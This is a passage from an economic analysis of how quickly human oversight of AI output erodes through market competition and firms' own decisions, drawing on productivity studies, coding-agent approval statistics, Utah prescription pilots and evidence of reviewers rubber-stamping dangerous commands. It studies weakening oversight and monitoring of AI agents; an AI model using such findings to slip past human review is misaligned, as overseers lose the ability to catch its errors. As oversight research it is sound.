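| 0.7 | 0.38 | 15 | 26 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 5.6 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

When AI handles 30% of the work, firms with oversight take 67 years to fall to a tenth of the market, even with the fastest response. No forecast of an industry's structure is reliable over that long a period, so in practice lost market share will not remove oversight at this stage. When AI handles 90% of the work, the same fall takes 6 to 30 years, and when it handles all of the work, 2 to 10 years. These two rows assume that κ stays the same at cost gaps far larger than the gap of 0.40 log points from which it was derived.

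The loss is gradual even in the middle of the table's range. With a share of 0.9 and a κ of 0.225, firms with oversight would hold 25% of the market after five years, 10% after ten and just over 1% after twenty.

All these times are calculated from the gross cost of oversight. They are longer if we subtract the losses that reviewers prevent. If the AI makes errors in 1% of tasks and firms bear the full loss, as in one case in the previous section, the cost gap at a share of 0.9 falls from 0.97 to 0.43. The fall to a tenth then takes 13 years instead of 6 with the highest κ, and 68 years instead of 30 with the lowest.

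### Staff numbers and fading advantages

Decker and colleagues measured growth in employment, but a forecast of market share needs growth in sales. The two can differ greatly for a firm that uses AI. A rival that dismisses its reviewers and then doubles its sales might employ fewer people than before, so it would appear to be shrinking in a regression on employment. A milder form of the same error could occur with older technology if productive plants bought machines instead of hiring. They found no sign of this in high-tech manufacturing, where investment in equipment also became less responsive to productivity after 2000. Elsewhere in manufacturing, investment became more responsive after the 1980s, so employment may understate how much those plants expanded.

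κ may also be too low because most productivity advantages don't last. Decker and colleagues found in the 2018 version that about 60–70% of a plant's advantage remained a year later, and in a later appendix they put the figure at 80% for the 1980s. A manager who expects a lead to fade has little reason to build a larger factory. But a firm that does without reviewers keeps its cost advantage every year that its competitors keep paying for theirs.

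The reward for expanding is about six to nine times as large when a cost advantage is permanent as when it fades. If a firm values next year's profit at 96% of this year's, a common assumption in these models, a permanent advantage is worth 25 times its first-year value. An advantage that shrinks to 65% of its previous size each year is worth 2.7 times its first-year value, and one that shrinks to 80% is worth 4.3 times. Growth would not speed up by the same factor, because hiring, financing and finding customers still take time, but a κ estimated from fading advantages is probably too low for a permanent cost gap.

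### The fall in the growth response since 2000

Decker and colleagues attribute the decline in the number of jobs moving between American businesses each year to firms responding less to differences in productivity. They rejected the other explanation they considered, that these differences had become smaller, because the differences had grown. Among young high-tech firms, the response in the 2000s was about half its 1990s level in manufacturing and about two thirds in the economy as a whole.

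Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024), in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, found a similar fall with a different method, which used only the unexpected part of each year's change in profitability and only plants that stayed open. The growth response fell from 0.113 in the 1980s to 0.064 in the 2000s. Plants also responded more to unfavourable surprises than to favourable ones. According to their estimates for the 2000s, a plant with a favourable surprise of 0.40 log points grew 2.0 points faster than a plant with no surprise, while one with an equally large unfavourable surprise grew 3.1 points slower. A firm that falls behind on costs may therefore shrink faster than its rival expands.

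Europe shows much the same trend. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) collected results from official company data in 19 countries, mostly for firms with at least 20 employees. The growth response fell in most countries, and the fall was statistically significant in about half of them. It was typically 2–6% of the initial level each year. For the 2000s, the only period it could compare with the United States, the paper reports a κ between 0.01 and 0.15 in European countries and cites 0.08 for the United States. At a share of 0.9, the fall to a tenth of the market would take 15 years with the highest European κ and 225 with the lowest.

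Extending the trend to the present would be a mistake. Biondi and colleagues estimate that κ in the United States fell by about 4.1% of its initial level a year between 2000 and 2013. At that rate, κ would have reached zero by about 2025, and more productive firms would no longer have grown faster than others.

The cause of the decline matters more for a forecast about AI, and the studies disagree about it. Cooper and colleagues attribute it mainly to the rising cost of hiring and dismissing staff. Their model fitted the data for the 2000s much worse when they kept these costs at their 1980s level. If they are right, κ could rise again in industries that use AI heavily, because a firm that expands by running more copies of an AI model avoids most of these costs.

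Biondi and colleagues used detailed data on German manufacturers and concluded that hiring and firing costs were an unlikely cause. Firms that became more productive had increasingly raised their markups, meaning the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. They had also moved to methods that needed less labour. A rival that responds to lower costs by raising its markup gives customers little reason to switch, so the markup explanation implies that κ will stay low. The shift away from labour means that employment growth understates sales growth, but this cannot fully explain the decline, because the movement of sales between European firms fell about as much as the movement of jobs.

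The German data are better for separating these causes because they record the prices of individual products. The American model uses a single number for the market power of all plants, so it is a weak test of whether productive firms in particular raised their markups. But German labour law and industry differ enough from their American counterparts that each explanation could be right in its own country.

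### Whether a standing advantage keeps winning customers

The replicator equation implies that a firm keeps growing faster than its rivals as long as it stays more productive than they are. Studies that relate sales growth directly to productivity find little evidence of this. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. More productive firms had persistently higher profits, but they grew only slightly faster, if at all. Differences in productivity explained roughly 3–5% of the variance in growth rates. A firm that saves money by dropping oversight might similarly earn higher profits for years while its competitors keep most of their customers.

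Dosi and colleagues suspected that the method understated the effect. It compared each firm only with its own average, so it could not attribute a firm's growth to productivity if both were consistently high. They corrected this and used a larger sample of 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Productivity, measured as value added per employee, now explained a median of 14% of the variance in sales growth across industries in Britain, 15% in the United States, 18% in Germany and 19% in France. These shares are still modest, and markets in Britain and the United States were no more selective than those in France and Germany.

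The pattern over time is a more serious problem for the equation than the low percentages. In the typical industry, 1% higher productivity this year went with about 0.2 points more sales growth this year, but 1% higher productivity last year went with about 0.2 points less. For a firm that stays 1% ahead, the two effects cancel from the second year on. Dosi and colleagues confirmed this by separating the level of productivity from its change, and found that the change accounted for nearly all of the explained variance. On this evidence, a rival that drops oversight would gain some customers that year and then grow no faster than anyone else.

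These results are compatible with the estimates from American factories, though the two may seem to conflict. Decker and colleagues compared plants that started the year with the same number of employees. A plant that is unusually productive for its size has room to grow, and their regression measures how quickly it grows, but not whether it keeps growing once it reaches the size that suits its productivity.

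The model in the online appendix implies that firms with oversight would stop losing market share. Each firm in the model sells a slightly different product, and a price 1% higher reduces the quantity it sells by about 3%. If hiring and firing cost nothing, a change in productivity causes a single change in a firm's size. Firms with oversight whose costs stayed higher would then keep a smaller but stable share of the market. The table shows that share if they started with half of the market, first using the model's response of 3% and then the much weaker response in the growth regressions.

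| Assumption | a = 0.3 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, any positive κ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One change in size, 3% for each 1% difference in cost | 44% | 5% | 0.01% |
| One change in size, 0.2% for each 1% difference in cost | 49.6% | 45% | 35% |

With the model's response, firms with oversight fall to a tenth of the market only if AI handles at least 85% of the work. With the weaker response, they keep more than a third even when their costs are 21 times as high, which is hard to believe of any business that must price above cost.

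Several features of the growth regressions could make selection look weaker than it is. Closed firms could not be told apart from firms with missing accounts in the data, so the regressions leave out the customers that failing firms lost. The industry categories were also broad, so two firms in the same category might make quite different products and not compete for customers. Finally, year-to-year changes in value added per employee include many temporary swings that customers have no reason to respond to.

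On the other hand, the 0.2 for the current year may be too high, because a firm that happens to sell more in a given year with the same staff will show higher productivity even if its methods haven't improved. Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that omitting influences such as a firm's age or research spending probably exaggerates the effect of productivity too.

American chain stores kept taking business from single-shop retailers for thirty years, which fits a continuing loss better than a single change in size. But the chains may have become steadily more productive during that time, causing a series of small one-time changes that would look the same. Growing AI use could produce a similar series, as each increase in the share of work handled by AI widens the cost gap and leads some more customers to switch.

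The choice between these models makes little practical difference at an AI-handled share of 0.3, because firms with oversight either settle at 44% of the market or more, or take at least 67 years to fall to a tenth of it. But it matters a lot at a share of 0.9, where a κ of 0.225 would take them down to a tenth of the market in ten years, while the growth regressions imply that they would lose about five percentage points of market share and keep the rest.

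## Allowing for firms that stay in business but drop oversight

In the previous section, an industry lost oversight only when customers moved to firms without it. Firms can also stop paying reviewers and keep their customers. The industry's average level of oversight may then fall much faster. The pace would depend on decisions inside firms, which neither the persistence coefficient nor the growth response measures.

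### The Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in an average into two parts. The geneticist George Price published it in the early 1970s to describe natural selection, but it holds for any group whose members grow, shrink and change. For an industry,

change in average oversight = between-firm change + within-firm change

Let z be the fraction of its AI output that a firm reviews, and s the firm's market share. The industry's average, Z, is the sum of s·z over all firms. If a prime marks next year's values,

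Z′ − Z = Σ(s′ − s)z + Σs′(z′ − z)

The first sum keeps each firm's practice as it was and counts only changes in market share. The second uses the new market shares and counts only changes in practice. When we multiply out the brackets, the s′z terms cancel and leave Σs′z′ − Σsz, the change in the average, so the equation holds whatever causes shares or practices to change. Price wrote the first sum as a covariance, which is negative when firms that review more of their output grow more slowly than the rest.

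Suppose that half the market is under oversight and AI handles 30% of the work, so that oversight adds 8.5% to a firm's costs and the cost gap d is 0.082. With the highest growth response from the previous section, a κ of 0.40, the between-firm change in a year is

−0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.082 = −0.008

or a loss of 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose that one in ten of the firms with oversight also dismisses its reviewers each year. Together these firms serve a tenth of the half of the market under oversight, so their decisions remove about 5 points. Roughly six-sevenths of the decline then comes from firms that are still in business.

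The one in ten is an assumption, but within-firm change is the larger part whenever the fraction of firms dropping oversight each year exceeds κ(1 − s)d. That threshold is 1.6% here, or about one firm in sixty.

The table shows how many years oversight takes to fall from half the market to a tenth of it, with κ set to 0.40 in every case where customers move.

| Firms with oversight that drop it each year | Customers stay put | Customers move, a = 0.3 | Customers move, a = 0.9 |
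|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 67 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 160 | 47 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 31 | 21 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 15 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

At an AI-handled share of 0.3, the result depends almost entirely on whether firms decide to keep their reviewers. At 0.9, the loss of customers alone removes nearly 10 points in the first year, about twice as much as one firm in ten giving up its reviewers. That figure assumes the highest estimate of κ. With the lowest, 0.075, the loss of customers would remove just under 2 points, and firms' decisions would again matter more.

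### Where productivity growth comes from

Nobody has applied this accounting to human oversight, but economists have long applied it to productivity. Dosi and colleagues applied it to the manufacturers in their growth regressions, replacing z with value added per employee and s with a firm's share of its industry's employment. In both sums they used the average of the two years' values, which splits equally between them the part of the change that comes from firms changing size and productivity together.

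In the median industry, the movement of employment between firms contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom. In Germany the figure was −1%, which means jobs moved slightly towards less productive firms. Nearly all the growth came from firms becoming more productive themselves.

The between-firm part, which captures efficient firms taking business from others, was close to zero, so most of the improvement must have come from existing firms changing how they worked. Firms can also produce more per employee by doing without reviewers, and this is easier to copy than most methods because it needs no new machinery or skills. I therefore expect it to spread mostly inside surviving firms too.

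Like the growth regressions, these figures leave out entry and exit, so they would exclude a start-up that never hires reviewers. Earlier studies found that entry and exit had a small effect in the United States and Israel and a larger one in Canada. The medians also hide wide variation. In computers and electronics, movement between firms supplied 51% of productivity growth in the United Kingdom, around 30% in France and the United States, and −3% in Germany. Productivity can also rise inside a firm for reasons unrelated to its methods, such as better prices for its products.

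The within-firm part was larger among big firms than among small and medium-sized ones, while productivity affected growth more among the smaller firms. If oversight follows the same pattern, large companies will mostly choose to drop it themselves, and small ones are more likely to lose customers while they still have it.

### How fast users and firms loosen review

The most detailed evidence on the pace of within-firm change comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

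Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble, which is a looser kind of oversight. But the comparison doesn't separate the two effects that the Price equation distinguishes. Some of the difference may come from individuals changing their habits, and some from the people who reach 750 sessions having been more relaxed about approval from the start.

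Anthropic's own staff loosened their control of the agent between August and December 2025. Their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Later figures point to a faster shift. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let through almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, while the invented industry above took a year to lose five points. The two measures differ, though, because a user who has written such a rule may still read the finished code.

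In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. An AI classifier now checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, and users see approval requests only in some cases. Users can switch back, and the change did not immediately apply to large corporate customers. But one supplier's decision can reduce human approval at many firms in the same week. A constant yearly rate of one firm in ten would not capture such a jump.

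At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell from 89% to 68% of code changes in about a year. That is a loss of nearly a quarter of the original coverage, well above the one in ten assumed in the example. The share of changes on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell proportionally more, from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

Yet people at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, though a smaller share of the total, because the number of changes roughly tripled. The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the lost review had not been catching much. This evidence is weak, because reversals don't measure security holes and other defects that take a long time to appear. He and colleagues also describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, with no limit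 on what developers could spend on it, so other firms may move more slowly.

Medicine is a slower case. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, under an agreement that suspends some of the state's rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the planned stages. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. The AI then works alone unless its rules call for a clinician, though the state's plan keeps random sampling in this last stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), each stage can begin only if there is evidence that the previous one was safe.

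Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch. Low volume may be part of the reason. The threshold is 250 reviews in every group of medicines, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made from January to September. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended.

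A second Utah pilot has a quicker timetable. Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams, and a physician approves each one for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI prescribes by itself and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year, so a company could go from having every prescription approved to having a sample reviewed within months if enough patients sign up.

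Both plans keep a physician involved to the end, so z in the Price equation has to be a fraction. If Nolla's weekly sample covered one prescription in ten, the firm would have cut its human review by 90%, but a forecaster who recorded only whether a firm employed a reviewer would see no change.

### Oversight in name only

The fraction of output reviewed can still be misleading, because it includes approvals given without thought. Oversight is nominal when the people assigned to check results sign off on them but would rarely notice a serious error.

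Mitchell and colleagues explain how real oversight turns into this. An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. Reviewers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Most approvals turn out fine, which reinforces the habit. The loss of practised skill, mentioned in the first section, makes this worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasion when it fails.

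Mitchell and colleagues add a further step specific to AI. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. They present this loop as a risk but do not measure it.

Anthropic has measured something close to the first part of the argument. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs without interruption, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their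 own code. But the decline over a session is what Mitchell and colleagues would predict.

Whether reviewers object depends on the kind of request as well as on how tired they are. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan gives a reviewer something to disagree with. A firm could probably keep its oversight effective for longer by asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose.

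The catch rate also affects the net cost of oversight. In the earlier example with 5% errors and full liability, a $20 review that caught 80% of the errors prevented $40 of losses per task. If reviewers catch fewer than 40% of the errors, the review costs more than it saves. At 13.6%, it prevents only $6.80 of losses, for a net cost of $13.20. Fading attention can therefore give a firm a financial reason to end oversight that was once profitable, even if its rivals and its AI haven't changed.

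Nominal oversight can also last a long time because it is cheap. Suppose a reviewer glances at each output and spends a tenth of the time that a proper check would take. At an AI-handled share of 0.9, oversight then adds about 17% to the firm's costs, compared with 165% for thorough review, so firms face far less competitive pressure to drop it. Where the law requires a human reviewer, firms have a further reason to keep the position but stop reviewing thoroughly. However, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that European data-protection regulators do not accept a token review.

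Some of this decline may be temporary, since people learned how far to trust search engines and may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them for authority to act, often in the middle of a long sequence of steps. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as the systems change. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from developers' own accounts, so the size of the effect in ordinary firms is uncertain.

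A firm could measure how well its reviewers work by planting known errors in the AI output they review and counting how many they catch. Multiplying that catch rate by the fraction of output reviewed would give a much better value for z. A firm that reviews 68% of its output and catches half of the planted errors has an effective z of 0.34. No public data of this kind seem to exist for any industry, so a forecaster has to either estimate when firms will stop paying for review or guess when review will stop being effective, which could happen years earlier.

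### Why firms drop oversight

The within-firm part of the Price equation measures changes in a firm's practice, but not the reasons for them. An insurer might dismiss its claims reviewers because a rival has cut prices and customers are leaving, or because it expects this to happen. It might also do so without pressure from rivals, because its owners want higher profits. Or the AI may have become so reliable that the reviewers no longer find enough errors to justify their wages.

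Dropping oversight is a response to competitive pressure only when the motive is fear of competitors. A monopolist also wants to save money, and a public hospital might reasonably stop checking a system that had proved itself. One way to separate the motives is to ask what the insurer would do if the law made every rival keep its reviewers. An insurer that feared losing customers would no longer need to dismiss its own, but one that wanted the savings or had good reason to trust the system would still have the same reason to do so.

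Trust in an AI is justified only if someone has checked its work. Utah's plan comes closest to meeting this standard, since physicians must compare their decisions with the AI's before the state lets them step back. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives Nolla a reason to be careful, because it forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI causes. The developers who approved dangerous commands had no similar basis for their trust.

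In the company that He and colleagues studied, the immediate cause was the internal order to double output. Competition may have inspired that target, but the study has no data on rivals, and an ambitious manager at a firm with little competition could have set the same one. Anthropic reports that business users of automated review submit about 25% more code changes, which would appeal to a firm regardless of what its competitors did. The cases above show that review can loosen quickly, but none isolates the fear of losing customers, so they don't show how much of that speed comes from competition.

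In the example, oversight fell by 5.7 points in the first year, including 0.8 points because customers moved to cheaper rivals. Competition accounts for all 5.7 points if every firm that dropped oversight did so out of fear, 1.8 if only one in five did, and 0.8 if none did. A forecaster should count the whole decline to predict when oversight will end, but only the competitive part to test the claim that competition removes oversight.

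Comparing firms that use the same AI but face different amounts of competition would give better evidence. If firms loosen review mainly because they fear rivals, they should do so first where customers switch easily, and soon after a rival cuts its prices. If they do it mainly because they trust the AI, they should loosen review after measured error rates fall, and a regulated water company should do so at about the same time as a software start-up. If they want to save money, both kinds of firm should loosen review, most of all where reviewers are expensive.

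## Correcting for cost gaps larger than those in the data

The estimates of λ and κ come from competitors whose costs differed for ordinary reasons, such as better managers or newer machines. AI could create much larger cost gaps, so a forecaster who relied on these estimates might expect human oversight to last years longer than it will. This objection holds only if the gaps exceed those in the data and larger gaps drive firms out faster than the models already allow.

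### How far apart competitors already are

Productivity varies widely among factories in the same narrow industry. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compares American plants by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs, not just labour. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same inputs. Syverson cites ratios above 5 to 1 for China and India.

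Syverson's American figure comes from 1977. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) reports an average difference of 1.078 log points, or 2.9 to 1, for 1997 to 2016. Part of the increase probably comes from its broader industry categories, but the spread has also grown on a consistent measure. *A Joint Project* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024) reports that the ratio between the 75th and 25th percentiles rose from about 1.6 in 1987 to 1.7 in 2021.

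The table shows where the running example's three gaps fall among the differences between real plants, again assuming that competitors pay the same prices for inputs.

| Comparison | Ratio | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with and without oversight, AI-handled share of 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| US plants, 75th and 25th percentiles, 2021 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| US plants, 90th and 10th percentiles, 1977 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
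| Firms with and without oversight, AI-handled share of 0.9 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| US plants, 90th and 10th percentiles, 1997–2016 | 2.9 | 1.08 |
| US plants, 99th and 1st percentiles, 1997–2016 | 9.4 | 2.25 |
| Firms with and without oversight, AI-handled share of 1 | 21 | 3.04 |

Only the last gap is larger than any in the table's data. The cost of oversight exceeds the recent 90–10 difference when AI handles more than 91% of the work, and it exceeds the difference between the 99th and 1st percentiles when AI handles more than 98.7%. Gaps larger than those in the data are even rarer after we subtract the losses that oversight prevents. If the AI makes errors in 1% of tasks and firms pay for all of those errors, oversight only about doubles a firm's costs even when AI handles all of the work.

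Ordinary differences between firms would also hide much of the effect of oversight. In the data of Cunningham and colleagues, the standard deviation of productivity within an industry averages 0.46 log points. If this spread persists, follows a bell curve and is unrelated to oversight, a firm with oversight would still have lower costs than a randomly chosen rival without it 45% of the time at an AI-handled share of 0.3. This would fall to 7% at a share of 0.9 and to practically zero at a share of 1.

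Output per worker varies even more. Dosi and colleagues found that a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its sector's average produced more than three times as much per worker as one equally far below. In the American data, the gap in output per hour between the 99th and 1st percentiles is about 21 to 1, which happens to match the running example at a share of 1. This isn't evidence of a 21-fold cost gap, because a plant with more machinery produces more per hour but also has to pay for the machinery.

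Total factor productivity is a better but still imperfect guide to costs. Most of these studies measure output by revenue, so a plant with a popular product can look efficient just because it charges more. They also don't account for differences in the quality of staff and management. Both problems exaggerate the cost gaps. But Syverson notes that efficient plants tend to charge lower prices, which makes their advantage look smaller than it is.

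A more serious limitation is that these gaps mostly fade within a few years, whereas a firm that pays for oversight has the extra cost every year. Many plants at the bottom of the ranking are in a bad period that ends when they recover or close. The data show that gaps of 3 to 1 are common at any one time, but not that a firm can survive such a gap for a decade.

Profit data cover a narrower range than productivity data. Eklund and Lappi excluded every observation with a return on assets below −25%. Take a firm whose assets equal its yearly revenue and whose profit margin is 5%. If competition halved its prices and its costs stayed the same, its return would be −45%, and their sample would exclude it. The objection is stronger against λ than against κ because productivity studies include many plants with costs two or three times those of a competitor, while some profit studies exclude the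 losses that would follow if prices fell to the competitor's level.

### What a larger gap does in three models

In the partial adjustment model behind λ, the half-life is the same for gaps of any size. With a λ of 0.5, an extra return of 3 points falls to 1.5 points in a year, and one of 30 points falls to 15. But larger gaps take longer to shrink to a given size. The 3-point gap falls to 1 point after 1.6 years, and the 30-point gap after 4.9 years.

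In the share equation, doubling the cost gap d halves the time that firms with oversight take to fall from half the market to a tenth. But d is the logarithm of the cost ratio, so a firm with 100 times its rival's costs loses its market only twice as fast as a firm with 10 times its rival's costs. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to the price of AI than the cost ratio is. At an AI-handled share of 1, the ratio ranges from 5 to 101 across plausible model prices, but with a κ of 0.225 the time falls only from 6.1 to 2.1 years.

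A third approach is to work out when a firm runs out of money. Let a firm have yearly revenue of 100, costs of 95 and cash of 20. Its rivals cut their prices, and it matches them and sells as much as before. Then

years until the cash is gone = cash / (costs − new revenue)

After an 8% price cut, the firm's revenue is 92, it loses 3 a year, and its cash lasts 6.7 years. After a 50% cut, it loses 45 a year and its cash lasts about five months. Making the cut about six times as deep therefore makes the firm fail fifteen times as fast.

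The reason is that the first 5 percentage points of any price cut only use up the firm's profit. The firm can survive a 5% cut indefinitely, while a 6% cut exhausts its cash in 20 years, a 10% cut in 4 years and a 20% cut in 16 months. Cuts deeper than 20% make less difference, because the cash would last two and a half months even if the price fell to zero.

If rivals passed on all their savings and kept the same profit margin, they could cut prices by roughly 8% at an AI-handled share of 0.3, by 62% at 0.9, and by 95% at 1. But if prices follow the pattern of abnormal profits, they fall gradually. With a λ of 0.5, half of the cut has happened after one year and three-quarters after two. The last row of the table is based on this gradual fall and on the firm saving whatever profit it makes in the meantime.

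| Model | a = 0.3 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial adjustment, λ = 0.5: half of the rival's abnormal profit gone | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Share equation, κ = 0.225: firms with oversight fall from half the market to a tenth | 119 years | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| Cash, full price cut at once: firm fails | 6.7 years | 4 months | under 3 months |
| Cash, prices fall gradually with λ = 0.5: firm fails | 10.5 years | 15 months | 12 months |

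The rows date different events, so they need not agree. λ also has a new use in the last row, because it affects how long the firm survives. Survival depends mostly on the firm's cash and profit margin when the gap is small, but when the gap is very large, the cash would run out within months at the new prices, so survival depends mostly on how long prices take to fall. At a share of 0.9, raising λ from 0.35 to 0.75 delays failure from about one year to two, whereas doubling the firm's cash delays it by only seven months.

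The cash figures are too short for the early stages. A single rival without oversight has no reason to cut its prices by 62% when a 5% cut would win as many customers as it can serve. Prices approach the costs of firms without oversight only when several of them compete with one another and can supply most of the market. Until then, firms with oversight face a much smaller price cut than the cost gap would allow.

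Rather than match every price cut until its cash runs out, a firm can borrow, ask its owners for more capital, keep its prices and serve fewer customers, or dismiss the reviewers. The cash calculation gives how long a firm can last if it does none of these. A forecaster could take an actual firm's cash and margin from its accounts, but would still have to guess the size of the price cut.

### Evidence on whether large profit gaps close faster

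There is some evidence that the partial adjustment model may be wrong about large gaps. Fama and French found that American firms' profitability moves back towards its mean faster when it is below the mean, and also when it is further from the mean in either direction. A λ estimated mainly from ordinary firms would then overstate how long an extreme profit lasts.

*Forecasting profitability and earnings: a study of the UK market* (Allen and Salim, 2005) applied the same method to about 987 UK companies a year from 1982 to 2000, but found no significant difference between large and small deviations in how quickly they shrank. Profitability moved about 25% of the way back to its mean each year, which corresponds to a λ of 0.75.

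Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, in *The competitive environment hypothesis revisited*, offer a reason why distance might matter. Entering or leaving a market has fixed costs, so a slightly unusual profit may not be worth reacting to. In their model, profits drift freely inside a band around the average and return towards it only once they are outside:

- above the band, next year's profit = upper edge + λ × (this year's profit − upper edge), plus a shock
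- inside the band, next year's profit = this year's profit, plus a shock
- below the band, the first rule applies with the lower edge

They applied the band model to 156 large American manufacturers that survived from 1950 to 1999. For 55 of these firms, a standard test could not rule out pure drift, in which profits have no tendency to return. The band model described 33 of the 55 significantly better than pure drift, though only 21 at the stricter 5% level. The average band extended roughly 3 percentage points on either side of the average return on assets.

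This would produce the pattern that Fama and French found. With the edge at 3 points and a λ of 0.5, a profit 4 points above the average falls to 3.5 in a year, losing an eighth of its size. A profit 30 points above falls to 16.5, losing almost half. A researcher who ignored the band would conclude that larger profits fade faster. But even the largest profit never loses more than half its size in a year.

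For oversight, the band matters more when the cost gap is small. The invented net cost of 3 points of return used earlier is right at the band's edge. If a rival gained only 2 points by dropping its reviewers, other firms might never react, in which case any half-life would predict too fast a change.

The correction for larger gaps is modest. Allowing for the band where the data supported it lowered the average λ in the whole sample from 0.565 to 0.511, which shortens the half-life by about two months. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner assume the same λ above and below the band, and they have no data on firms that closed, so their sample omits the firms most likely to fail because of a large cost gap.

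The most recent of these studies, Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković's *Exploiting ergodicity in forecasts of corporate profitability* (2019), points in the opposite direction. It uses data on 465 American companies that lasted from 1980 to 2016. In its preferred model, competition pulls a firm's return towards the average by the same number of percentage points each year, however far away it is. If the pull were 2 points a year, a 6-point gap would take about three years to close and a 30-point gap about fifteen. The half-life would therefore grow in proportion to the gap.

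Mundt and colleagues tested the model by estimating it on twenty years of data and predicting the next six. Its errors were smaller than those of the alternatives, including the type of model that Fama and French used, and its advantage was clearest in the later years. The test is demanding, but it covers only long-lived companies. Mundt and colleagues suggest that Fama and French got a different result because their sample also included short-lived firms, whose profits behave differently. A firm with human oversight and much higher costs than its rivals could well be short-lived.

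The evidence is too divided to justify lowering λ for large gaps, and the range of 0.35 to 0.75 already allows for more variation than the band model would add. For gaps worth less than about 3 points of return, a forecaster could sensibly treat the half-life as a minimum.

The share equation could also fail at large gaps, if firms far behind their rivals lost customers disproportionately fast. Dosi and colleagues tested for this in their four countries, first by estimating the relation between productivity and sales growth without assuming its shape, and then by comparing firms of low, medium and high productivity. A straight line was adequate in both tests. Since firms in their sample were often a full log point apart, this supports using the same κ at an AI-handled share of 0.9 as at 0.3. It does not support doing so at a share of 1, where the gap is three times as large.

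Their data leave out closures, so they could still understate how fast the weakest firms lose customers. A firm far behind its rivals may keep most of its customers for some years and then lose all of them when it shuts. Less productive businesses are more likely to close, which Syverson calls a robust finding in almost every country and period. The κ estimates of Decker and colleagues count closures, so they are the safer choice for large gaps.

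### Whether AI raises the growth response

A rise in κ would speed up selection at every size of gap. Cunningham and colleagues list reasons why very productive businesses don't take over their industries: changing a firm's size is costly, regulation and other barriers protect weaker firms, and each further expansion adds less profit than the one before. AI could make expansion less costly because a firm can grow by running more copies of a model.

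The fastest-growing AI companies show how fast companies can grow when they face few of these obstacles. Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026) reports that revenue at the payments company's top AI customers grew by 120% in 2025 and at a rate of 175% in the first part of 2026. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, reached revenue of $1 billion a year in under two years and $2 billion three months later. AI companies also expand abroad sooner, reaching 42 countries in their first year by Stripe's count, compared with 25 for the fastest-growing software companies a few years earlier.

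This gives a rough value for κ. In the share equation, a small newcomer's market share grows at a rate of about κd, and growth of 175% a year is 1.01 log points. If all of that growth came from the cost gap of 0.97 that arises at an AI-handled share of 0.9, κ would be about 1, two and a half times the highest estimate from American factories. Firms with oversight would then fall from half the market to a tenth in 27 years at an AI-handled share of 0.3, 2.3 years at 0.9 and nine months at 1.

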